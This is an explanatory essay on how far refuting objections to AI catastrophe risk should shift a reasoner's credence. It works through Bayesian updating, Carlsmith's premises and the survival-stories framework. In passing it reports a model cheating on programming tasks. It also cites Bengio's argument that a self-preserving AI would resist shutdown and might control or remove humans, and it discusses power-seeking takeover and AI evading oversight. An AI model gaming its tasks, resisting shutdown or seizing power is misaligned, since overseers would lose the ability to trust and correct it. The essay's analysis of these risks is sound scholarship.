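# Whether refuting objections one by one should raise credence in AI catastrophe

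## Two questions about refuting objections to AI risk

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could lead to catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Others think this is unlikely or too remote to worry about. Much of the argument between them consists of sceptics giving reasons for doubt and believers replying to each one. Sceptics say, for instance, that such systems are far off, that people could switch a dangerous machine off, or that the machine would have no goals of its own. Because the same objections keep coming back, believers have compiled lists of them with an answer to each.

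The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* in 2024, after a year of public debates, many of them with Yann LeCun, a fellow AI researcher who disagrees with him. Each of its thirteen headings is addressed to people who hold a particular opinion, including those who think human-level AI is centuries away, those who expect it to be kind to us, and those who doubt that treaties will work. Bengio replies to those who expect kindness that a system with a goal of self-preservation would resist being turned off, and that controlling or removing the humans who might turn it off would be a plausible strategy.

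*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) drew on a wider range of material, including interviews and newspaper articles, and sorted the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Doubts about timing go under "Crux of Time Illusion", so readers see the doubt classed as an error before they learn what it is. In *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, the campaign group PauseAI later condensed the survey into six sceptical claims, each with a few lines of rebuttal.

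The longest of these collections may be the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI would be lethal. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares send readers there with any objection the book did not cover and ask them to submit whatever is missing. They answer *Aren't AIs just tools?* by saying that engineers grow these systems rather than craft them, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on programming tasks although neither its makers nor its users wanted it to. Under *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they answer that not knowing the date is no reason to think it distant, and note that forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their estimate for general AI from 2049 to 2033 in two years. A reviewer for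 the online magazine Lawfare acknowledged these extensive replies but still found the book's thesis unproven, because nobody had settled how hard it is to align an AI with human aims, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

Some entries on such lists have little to do with how likely a catastrophe is. Several of Bengio's headings concern policy, and a reader who comes to agree that treaties could work has, if anything, a reason to think catastrophe slightly less likely. Another common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does today. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this complaint as premises and a conclusion and found its causal claims poorly supported. But the complaint's conclusion is about distraction,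 and could be true or false whatever the chance of extinction. It also matters what an answer is meant to show. Bengio holds that, with stakes this high, one needs very strong evidence before concluding that there is nothing to worry about. An objection can fall well short of that standard and still be a fair reason to lower one's estimate of the risk.

### What should change a mind, and what does

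Suppose a sceptic says that people could always switch a dangerous system off, and a believer shows that this is wrong. The normative question is how much more likely a reasonable person should now think a catastrophe is. It concerns what the exchange supports, so its answer would be the same if no sceptic had ever changed her mind. The causal question is whether this sceptic doubted the risk because she thought people could switch the system off, and whether she will doubt it less now. Answering that requires studying people.

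If she does not change her mind, that alone is little evidence against the reply. She may be stubborn. She may have mentioned the off switch because it came to mind first, since the reasons people state are not always the causes of their beliefs. Or she may have better grounds that nobody has asked about, in which case she is right not to change her mind. Persuading people is no more reliable as evidence that a reply is good, because an eloquent bad reply can persuade them too. All of this applies equally to believers, whose belief may or may not rest on the reasons they state.

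Writers on AI risk often move from one question to the other without saying so. Yampolskiy's 2021 paper *AI Risk Skepticism* analysed the "root causes" of scepticism and suggested interventions to reduce it, at least among AI researchers. In the later survey of the same name, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy hoped to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", though they also wrote that they could not in good faith say whether any sceptic had a hidden agenda, and invited readers to ask about motives on both sides. Proving a critic's motive would not change whether the objection is sound.

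*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an online post that sorts dozens of sceptical positions, makes the most hopeful form of the causal claim. It says that many sceptics rest their view on a single sub-issue, in which case one good reply might often be enough. The post offers no direct evidence for this, only polling on how common each position is. In a British poll, among people who put the risk below 1 per cent, 34 per cent said that AI would be unable to defeat humanity and 35 per cent that it would not want to. The most popular explanation, at 61 per cent, was that civilisation will have been destroyed by then. These figures add up to 130 per cent, so many respondents must have given more than one reason. The most popular reason is missing from both Bengio's thirteen headings and PauseAI's six claims. A poll of this kind records which explanations people accept but does not test what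 would change their minds.

### Bayes' rule and the refuted objection

The normative question has a standard mathematical treatment. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone whose credence in AI catastrophe is 20 per cent thinks it one chance in five, or, in the language of betting, gives it odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the theorem that fixes how evidence should change a credence, is at its simplest when one writes it in odds:

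odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is that people examined an objection and found that it failed.

The off switch example can be worked through with invented figures. If a catastrophe is coming, the claim that people will be able to prevent it with a switch must be wrong, and a reader thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody will show why. If no catastrophe is coming, the claim may still be wrong, since safety could come from some other source, and the reader puts the chance of a successful refutation at 60 per cent. The likelihood ratio for a successful refutation is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. If the reader's odds of catastrophe were 1 to 4, the refutation changes them to 1.5 to 4, which raises the reader's credence from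 20 per cent to about 27 per cent.

People tend to forget the 60 per cent. Poor objections circulate against false claims as well as true ones. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy* argued that the right answer to a bad idea is often too subtle for the general public, who fall back on bad criticisms, and gave AI doom as an example. To the extent that this is right, the 60 should move up towards the 90, and the likelihood ratio down towards 1, where the evidence makes no difference.

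The reader should also work out what would have followed had the objection held up. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave that name to a simple consequence of probability theory: the credences you might end up with, each weighted by its chance of coming about, must average out to the credence you have now. Write H for catastrophe, E for a successful refutation, and read the upright bar as "given":

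P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a complaint about witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee made in 1631. Courts took an accused woman's fear as proof of guilt, but they took calm as proof too. Fear and calm cannot both be evidence of guilt, because if calm makes guilt more likely, fear has to make it at least a little less likely. By the same rule, a believer who raises her credence in AI catastrophe whenever an objection fails must be ready to lower it whenever one survives.

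With the figures above, the reader gives the refutation a 66 per cent chance of succeeding (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), in which case her credence should rise from 20 to about 27 per cent. If the objection survives, which has a 34 per cent chance, her credence should drop to about 6 per cent. The average of 27 and 6, weighted by these probabilities, is 20. The drop is larger than the rise because she thought it less likely.

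Now suppose she has watched dozens of these exchanges and is almost sure the reply will succeed. She puts the chance at 99 per cent if a catastrophe is coming and 96 per cent if not. A successful refutation then raises her credence in catastrophe from 20 per cent to 20.5 per cent, while a surviving objection would lower it to 6 per cent. If she had been certain that the refutation would succeed, hearing it would not change her credence.

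It also matters who made the objection. *Updating on Bad Arguments* (2024), another LessWrong post, gives the example of a friend, Richard, who believes that the last common ancestor of octopus and cuttlefish was intelligent. You put this at 10 per cent and expect Richard to argue well, but his argument turns out to be worthless. Your credence should now be lower than 10 per cent, and lower still if Richard is the world expert on the subject, because you had expected a better argument. Similarly, a believer in AI risk learns more when a formidable critic's objection fails than when a careless critic's does. The mere existence of a reply is very weak evidence. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that between perfect reasoners silence looks like conceding, so both sides have an incentive to keep arguing indefinitely.

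Armstrong (2013), in *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, applied the rule directly to AI risk. If the critics had succeeded, one would have lowered one's estimate of the risk, so their failure must raise it. Armstrong thought that about 70 per cent of the strength of the AI risk argument came from the failure of counter-arguments, and only 30 per cent from the argument itself. The rule does imply that the estimate should rise, provided the critics really failed and the outcome was in some doubt, but it does not imply the 70 per cent figure. Armstrong also described answering critics as "a kind of paint-by-numbers process", in which one restates much the same argument with a new emphasis. A reader who can predict the next refutation that clearly has already included most of its effect in their estimate.

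Readers raised two difficulties at the time. The first was that strong believers are poor judges of whether a criticism has failed, and Armstrong agreed that this was a problem. The second was that if experts' failure to refute a claim counts in its favour, its failure to convince them should count against it. The reply was that it should count against the claim only if a good argument would have convinced them. The normative question therefore depends partly on the causal one, because how much weight to give an expert's continued doubt depends on what that doubt responds to.

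### Reasons against a conclusion and gaps in the case for it

Objections also differ in what they would achieve if sound. The philosopher John Pollock worked out the distinction for everyday reasoning, in which conclusions are reasonable but open to revision. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, he imagines someone who has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that some are not. Pollock calls this a *rebutting defeater*, a reason to think the conclusion is false. Then Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Pollock calls this an *undercutting defeater*. It gives her a reason to doubt that Herbert's word is good evidence, but no reason to think that all swans are white, since even an incompetent ornithologist may be right.

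*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) contains both kinds of objection. Grace examines the argument that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, that their goals will probably be disastrous by human standards, and that such systems would be able to take control of the future. One of Grace's objections is that "goal-directed" changes meaning during the argument. Businesses will pay for systems that are goal-directed in the loose sense of reliably getting a job done. The danger comes from systems that are goal-directed in a stricter sense, which always do whatever best serves their goal and so have a reason to seize anything that might help. Evidence that loosely goal-directed systems are coming is not by itself evidence that strictly goal-directed ones are. This is an undercutting objection because, if Grace is right, it removes one reason to expect dangerous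 systems, but they might arrive anyway.

Elsewhere Grace argues that a system trained to have human-like goals may well end up with something close to them. Image generators learn what human faces look like and almost never omit the nose, so perhaps AI can learn human values about as well. This is a rebutting objection because it gives a positive reason to expect goals people would find acceptable. Grace grants that the argument would fail if training produced a system that only pretended to share those values.

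On Pollock's account, answering either kind of objection *reinstates* the original argument. Once Simon has discredited Herbert, the white swans support their conclusion exactly as strongly as before. So a person who hears an objection to AI risk, lowers her credence, and then hears a good reply should mostly return to where she began. This can feel like progress towards the believer's view because her last change in credence was upwards. She should end above her starting point only to the extent that her initial credence already allowed for the chance that an objection of this sort would hold.

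How far her credence should rise depends partly on the kind of objection. Suppose she starts at 20 per cent and gives an objection a one in three chance of surviving. If the objection is undercutting, its survival would remove one support for the case and leave the others, which might lower her credence to 14 per cent. Conservation of expected evidence then requires its refutation to raise her credence to 23 per cent. If the objection is rebutting and its survival would have lowered her credence to 6 per cent, its refutation should raise it to 27 per cent. The 14 per cent figure is the hardest to justify, because it depends on how much of the case rested on the lost support and on whether catastrophe could still come about without it.

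## Why it matters whether an argument needs all its premises or only one

A *conjunctive* argument needs all its premises to be true, so one sound objection defeats it. A *disjunctive* argument needs only one true premise, so a sceptic has to refute them all. Refuting the same objection can therefore matter a lot in one argument and very little in another. Writers on AI risk use both forms, and they often disagree about which form the argument has.

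### Six premises that must all be true

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier premises being true. The premises concern AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how having power over people would affect those plans.

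| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 8% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 13% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 8% |
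| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 13% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that the estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. The central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on Carlsmith's mood. Using low figures for every premise gave a total of about 1 per cent, and using high figures gave about 40 per cent.

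The last column of the table shows the most a believer could achieve by refuting objections to one premise alone. Carlsmith's total is the product of six probabilities, including 40 per cent for the third premise. If a believer answered every doubt about that premise and so made it certain, the total would rise to the product of the other five, about 13 per cent. In general, making a premise certain divides the total by that premise's probability, so the total rises only slightly if the premise was already probable. Real refutations achieve less than this maximum, because they may be mistaken.

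On Carlsmith's figures, a reader who sees twenty objections to the third premise fail should still put the probability of catastrophe no higher than 13 per cent, though the case may feel overwhelming to her. If she also became certain of the fifth premise, she would reach 32 per cent. Becoming certain of the fourth as well would bring her only to 49 per cent, because she would still doubt that anyone will be able to build such systems by 2070, or want to. Events since 2021 have tested the first premise most. Someone who now regards it as settled, and changes nothing else, gets 8 per cent.

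These ceilings assume that a reply affects only one premise, but many replies affect several. For example, one objection is that engineers would notice dangerous behaviour early and correct it. This is a reason to doubt the third premise, because a system that misbehaves in testing is unattractive to deploy, and also the fourth and fifth, because early accidents would make people more cautious. If a good reply raised the probability of the third premise from 40 to 60 per cent, the fourth from 65 to 80 and the fifth from 40 to 50, the total would rise to 12 per cent. That is almost as high as if the reply had removed all doubt about the third premise and left the others unchanged. A believer deciding which objections are most worth answering should therefore look for those that bear on several uncertain premises at once.

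### Four routes, any one of which is enough

Believers often put the case the other way round and say that there are many ways for AI to go wrong. Suppose there are four: a system escapes human control, terrorists use AI to design a virus, automated weapons start a war, or people gradually hand the economy over to machines and cannot get it back. To find the chance that at least one leads to catastrophe, work out the chance that none does and subtract it from 1:

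P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄)

If each of the four routes has an independent 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, the total chance is 34 per cent. If a sceptic then seems to prove that the virus is impossible, the total falls to 27 per cent. It returns to 34 per cent when a believer refutes the proof. An equally convincing objection to one of Carlsmith's premises would have reduced the total for his argument to zero.

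The reader may end up a little above 34 per cent if her original figure already allowed for the objection. Suppose she had given the objection an even chance of being sound, and would otherwise have put the probability of the virus route at 20 per cent. The refutation then raises that route to 20 per cent and her total to 42 per cent. To raise the total much further, a believer would do better to prove that one route is nearly certain than to defend all four against objections, because one nearly certain route makes the total nearly certain whatever the chances of the others.

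The formula depends heavily on the routes being independent. If the four routes were bound to happen together or not at all, the total would be 10 per cent, and if no two could happen together, it would be 40. In practice the routes share assumptions. All four need AI to become very capable, for example. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI becomes very capable, and that each route has a 20 per cent chance if it does. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the total is now 30 per cent. A sound objection to the shared assumption would rule out all four routes, and refuting every objection to it would raise the total to 59 per cent. The argument as a whole is conjunctive, because it needs both the shared assumption and at least one of the routes.

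### Survival stories

Anyone who denies a conjunctive argument is making a disjunctive one. Carlsmith's argument fails if such systems are impossible to build, if nobody has much reason to build them, or if any of the other four premises is false. Each premise in an argument for catastrophe therefore corresponds to a way of being safe. Carlsmith restated the argument in this form in an appendix, assigning 35 per cent to the first way of being safe, 20 per cent to the second and so on, which makes the probability of safety about 95 per cent.

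In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four stories and argue that humanity survives if any one of them comes true. In *technical plateau*, scientists never find out how to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. In *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. In *alignment*, powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In *oversight*, people reliably detect and disable any that would destroy humanity. They look thousands of years ahead and count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive, but not cases in which AI only rules politically. Their totals therefore cannot be compared directly with Carlsmith's.

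Suppose each story has an even chance of failing, independently of the others. All four must fail for a catastrophe to happen, and the chance of that is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 6.25 per cent. Each time a believer refutes one of the stories, the chance of catastrophe doubles, as the middle column below shows.

| Stories refuted | Catastrophe, if the stories are independent | Catastrophe, if they share a cause |
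|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25% | 21% |
| One | 12.5% | 41% |
| Two | 25% | 60% |
| Three | 50% | 79% |
| All four | 100% | 100% |

In the independent case, the first refutation adds about 6 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, and the last adds 50. A reader who has heard only two stories refuted should therefore still think survival much more likely than catastrophe, even though the believer has won every exchange so far.

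The right-hand column assumes that whether each of the four stories fails depends partly on how fast AI advances. Rapid progress makes a technical plateau less likely, leaves less time to agree on a ban, and gives researchers less time to work on alignment and oversight. If progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and each story has a 20 per cent chance of failing when it is slow and an 80 per cent chance when it is fast, each story still fails half the time overall. But the chance that all four fail is now 21 per cent, and the first refutation adds 20 points, because learning that one story has failed also makes it more likely that progress is fast and that the others will fail.

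The stories can also be linked in the opposite way, so that the failure of one makes another more likely to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that accidents may finally persuade humanity to ban dangerous research. They imagine a powerful system that nearly destroys a city in 2030. Safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed enough to intervene, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If this is realistic, evidence that oversight will fail makes a ban somewhat more likely, so refuting the oversight story should raise one's credence in catastrophe by less than the table suggests.

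Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that each story fails given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply those figures, so their calculations do not assume independence. This is correct, but it requires someone to estimate things few people have clear intuitions about, such as how well oversight would work in a world where powerful AI exists, nobody has banned it and alignment has failed.

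They try several sets of figures. A pessimist who gives each story a 10 per cent chance, once the earlier ones have failed, puts the probability of destruction at 66 per cent. A strong optimist who gives each 90 per cent puts it at one in ten thousand. A reader who trusts mainly in alignment gives the four stories 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent, in the order above, and gets 22 per cent. One who trusts mainly in a ban gives them 5, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and gets 48 per cent. The pessimist's probability that each story fails is nine times the strong optimist's, but the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times as high.

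Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5 per cent. They point out that even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance must give alignment and oversight together more than a 75 per cent chance in the remaining cases to keep the risk below that. The strength of this argument depends on how implausible one finds those two figures. Both are well short of certainty, and a reader with good evidence for either plateau might go higher. An optimist can use the calculation to work out how much confidence she needs, but she has to look at the evidence to decide whether to have it.

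Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do not claim to have refuted any of the stories. In a later reply to critics, they wrote that their challenges to alignment do not prove that it will fail and only lower its probability. Partial challenges to several stories can still raise the probability of catastrophe substantially. If they reduced the chance of each of the four stories from 50 to 40 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 6.25 to 13 per cent, slightly more than if one story were impossible and the others stayed at 50 per cent.

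The table reaches 100 per cent only if there is no fifth way to survive. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list is not obviously complete, so multiplying the probabilities that the four ways fail gives an upper bound on the risk. He gave the example of a world with many superhuman AI systems, where some are aligned and hold the others back. Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add it. If this fifth way also has an independent one-half chance of succeeding, the probability of catastrophe starts at about 3 per cent, and refuting the original four raises it only to 50 per cent.

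They doubted, though, that their list left out much of importance. Someone who wants to know whether a friend will come to a party can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for an entirely different reason. But people know why guests miss parties because they have seen it happen many times. Nobody has yet seen a civilisation live alongside AI much more capable than itself, so there is little experience to support confidence that their list is complete.

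Carlsmith's list of things that must all go wrong leaves out some catastrophes. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy one by accident, so a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. Carlsmith therefore called the total a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. Dung recommended also using the other kind of estimate, based on a list of things that could save humanity, because that list leaves out some rescues instead.

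### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some believers think Carlsmith's method itself makes the answer too low. In 2016 Yudkowsky used the name *multiple-stage fallacy* for listing the stages on the way to an event, giving each a probability and multiplying the probabilities into a small number. His main example was an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each stage and arrived at about 2 per cent overall. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but the figure on prediction markets was 74 per cent.

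Yudkowsky thought that forecasters who estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages tend to make three mistakes. First, they forget to ask how likely each stage is given that all the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has won the early rounds is probably stronger than he looked, and people who only imagine him winning revise their view of him less than they would if they saw it happen. Second, they overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look improbable. Yudkowsky thought this third mistake was especially dangerous for people who have read a lot about overconfidence and hesitate to say 90 per cent.

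Careful readers may also be on guard against a better-known mistake, the conjunction fallacy of judging a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* asks whether Kamala Harris was more likely to become the next president, or to become president after Joe Biden's removal from office. The second cannot be more likely, since it is only one way for the first to happen. That rule and the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities are both sound. Yudkowsky's complaint is about the figures people multiply.

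Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, will work. In reply to the post, Kaufman said that every probability in his estimate was conditional on the earlier stages going well, and that he had left out alternative routes because one route was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. One surprising nomination is weak evidence about a widely used method, particularly as Yudkowsky picked the case after the surprise. It is better evidence for the narrower point that Silver should have given his later stages higher probabilities.

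In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares suspected that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent came from the number of stages in the argument. He argued that if someone breaks an argument into *n* stages and tries to look reasonably uncertain about each, the total will tend towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5 per cent for six stages and 12.5 per cent for three, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them. For a three-premise version of the argument, Soares gave 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. For the six-premise version, he quickly chose 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which multiply to 69 per cent. He meant both sets to describe the same beliefs, so adding stages lowered his estimate by 8 percentage points even though he was watching for the effect. Most of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith must have another source, however,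 because Carlsmith's figures for the same three premises were 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which also give about 5 per cent.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments really are conjunctive. Predicting that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you makes several separate claims, and it is right to multiply their probabilities. Merging premises can hide how much has to go right for the argument to work. Carlsmith also thought that three premises was close to the minimum, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard, and humanity has to fail at it. The agreement between the three-premise and six-premise totals is only weak support for them, because Carlsmith deliberately made the figures consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six.

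Soares made some headway on the fourth and fifth premises. He argued that few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to disempower humanity. If so, the fifth premise is much more likely once the fourth is true. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and had been thinking about changing the fifth premise's probability for this reason. Doubling it from 40 to 80 per cent would double the overall probability of catastrophe to about 10 per cent.

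Soares's other complaint was that Carlsmith had treated catastrophe as requiring many conditions to hold, and survival as requiring only one of them to fail. As an illustration, Soares supposed that survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent would multiply them to get a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might well survive even if not all three held, for example if researchers had less than twenty years but the problem turned out to be easy.

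Exactly one of survival and catastrophe will happen, so readers can check their estimates by making sure the two probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent for catastrophe and the 22.5 per cent for survival add up to only 27.5 per cent, so a reader who finds both reasonable must revise at least one. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger objected that so low a figure for catastrophe shows a great deal of confidence. An estimate of 5 per cent for catastrophe is also an estimate of 95 per cent for safety, and it needs support in that form too.

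### How splitting a claim changes people's estimates

Psychologists have found that people's probability estimates depend on how finely the possibilities are divided. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had various causes. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave it 58 per cent on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately and gave them 22, 18 and 33 per cent, which adds up to 73. The three categories together cover the same deaths as "natural causes", so the difference must come from the description.

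Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge a claim by comparing the *support* they can think of for it with the support for its alternative:

judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Naming the parts of a claim reminds people of support they would otherwise have missed, so the parts together usually have more support than the whole. Suppose someone has one unit of support for catastrophe and four for survival, and so puts the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent. If she reads a list of survival stories that raises survival's support to six, her estimate falls to 14 per cent. If she instead reads a list of routes to catastrophe that doubles catastrophe's support to two, her estimate rises to 33 per cent. Either list can change her estimate without containing any new evidence.

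This also bears on Carlsmith's method, because each added premise is another way for the argument to fail. But splitting a possibility into specific examples does not always raise estimates of its probability. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that naming atypical examples could lower them, apparently because people then thought about weak cases. A long list of far-fetched disasters might therefore make catastrophe seem less likely.

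People tend to give too little weight to possibilities that a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and so on, and a last branch for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram assigned about 8 per cent of failures to the last branch. A second group saw the diagram with several of the main branches removed. Those failures now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch's share should have risen to about 47 per cent, but the second group gave it only 14. Experienced mechanics also allowed too little for the missing branches.

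Someone who studies a list of four survival stories is in a similar position to the second group. She will probably give too little weight to ways of surviving that are not on the list, so she is likely to overestimate the chance of catastrophe after hearing all four refuted. A list of routes to catastrophe can similarly mislead a sceptic, who may feel safer than she should after dismissing every route on it. Readers can partly protect themselves by writing down an overall estimate before they look at a list, and by breaking survival and catastrophe down in equal detail when they revise it.

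## How far one refuted objection should move a credence

To apply Bayes' rule to a refuted objection, a reader has to guess how often such objections fail when a catastrophe is coming and how often they fail when it is not. Few people have any feel for those figures. It is easier to estimate the chance that the objection is sound, and how likely a catastrophe would be in either case. Write *r* for the chance that the objection is sound. The reader's credence in catastrophe is then:

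P(catastrophe) = r × P(catastrophe | sound) + (1 − r) × P(catastrophe | unsound)

One objection is that engineers would notice dangerous behaviour early and correct it. The reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that this is right. If it is, she would put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent, since somebody might still release a dangerous system on purpose. If it is wrong, she would put the chance at 15 per cent, because she has other reasons to doubt that a catastrophe will happen. Her credence in catastrophe is therefore 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 15, or 11.1 per cent.

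If somebody now proves that the objection fails, the first term disappears and her credence rises to 15 per cent. The gain is 3.9 percentage points, which is r multiplied by the 13-point gap between 2 and 15. It is small because her 11.1 per cent already reflected her view that the objection was probably wrong. Proof that the objection was sound would have lowered her credence by 9.1 points.

Conclusively refuting an objection can multiply a reader's credence in catastrophe by at most 1 ÷ (1 − r), where r is the probability she had given the objection of being sound. The increase is that large only if a sound objection would have ruled out catastrophe altogether. If r is 30 per cent, the limit is 1.43. The refutation alone can justify doubling her credence only if she had given the objection at least an even chance of being sound. If she hadn't but her credence still doubled, she either overreacted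 or learned something else from the reply.

This is Bayes' rule in another form. On the reader's figures, the objection fails in 95 per cent of the cases where a catastrophe happens and in 67 per cent of those where none does. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.4, which raises her credence in catastrophe from 11.1 to 15 per cent.

The same refutation should raise some people's credence more than others'. A sceptic who thinks catastrophe is 2 per cent likely if the objection is sound and 15 per cent likely if it isn't, and who gives the objection an 80 per cent chance of being sound, starts at 4.6 per cent and gains 10.4 points when it is refuted. Someone who accepts the same 2 and 15 per cent but gives the objection a 1 per cent chance of being sound gains 0.13 points. The refutation should change nothing for a reader who gave the objection no chance, perhaps because AI progress had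 overtaken it, or who thought catastrophe equally likely either way.

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used the same formula to work out how far to trust a report's estimate that some disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening. Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The reader should then put the chance of disaster at just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Sceptics about AI catastrophe are in a similar position when they rely on a single objection. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of an objection that would make catastrophe impossible, and who would otherwise put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent, should still put it at 0.75 per cent.

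### Refutations that may be mistaken

Readers seldom get proof that an objection is unsound, only a reply that looks convincing and may be wrong. Suppose that replies look successful against 90 per cent of unsound objections and 50 per cent of sound ones. Out of 100 objections like the one about engineers, 70 are unsound and 30 are sound. Replies will seem to refute 63 of the unsound ones and 15 of the sound ones, so 15 of the 78 apparent refutations are mistaken. After seeing one apparent refutation, the reader should lower r from 30 per cent to 15 ÷ 78, or about 19 per cent. Her credence in catastrophe then rises to 12.5 per cent, little more than a third of the way from 11.1 to 15.

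| What the reader has seen | Chance the objection is sound | Credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No reply yet | 30% | 11.1% |
| A certain refutation | 0% | 15% |
| A fallible reply that looks successful | 19% | 12.5% |
| A fallible reply that looks unsuccessful | 68% | 6.1% |
| Two independent fallible replies that both look successful | 12% | 13.5% |

These figures assume that a reply is evidence about catastrophe only through its bearing on whether the objection is sound. They also depend much more on how often replies appear to succeed against sound objections (50 per cent) than on how often they appear to succeed against unsound ones (90 per cent). Raising the second rate to 100 per cent, with the first unchanged, would put the reader's credence in catastrophe at 12.7 per cent after an apparent refutation. Lowering the first to 10 per cent, with the second still at 90, would put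 it at 14.4 per cent.

Experiments suggest how often people accept a bad reply. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions a single AI adviser argued against the judge's first answer. Judges switched to the correct answer 75 per cent of the time when the adviser was right, but gave up a correct answer 51 per cent of the time when it was wrong. If the reader is as easily led, an apparent refutation should raise her credence only to 12.1 per cent. Medical claims differ from claims about AI risk, but there is no obvious reason to expect people to judge AI risk better, since nobody can look up the answer.

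Judges did better when a second AI argued the other side. Among judges who were strongly confident at first, debates changed 33 per cent of the wrong answers and 13 per cent of the right ones. A reader with those rates would end with a credence of 13.1 per cent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference with claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. People who heard one AI expert argue one side went from 51.3 per cent correct to 48.8, a change that could be due to chance. Those who heard both sides went from 41.3 to 57.6, though they had more room to improve because they started below the accuracy of guessing.

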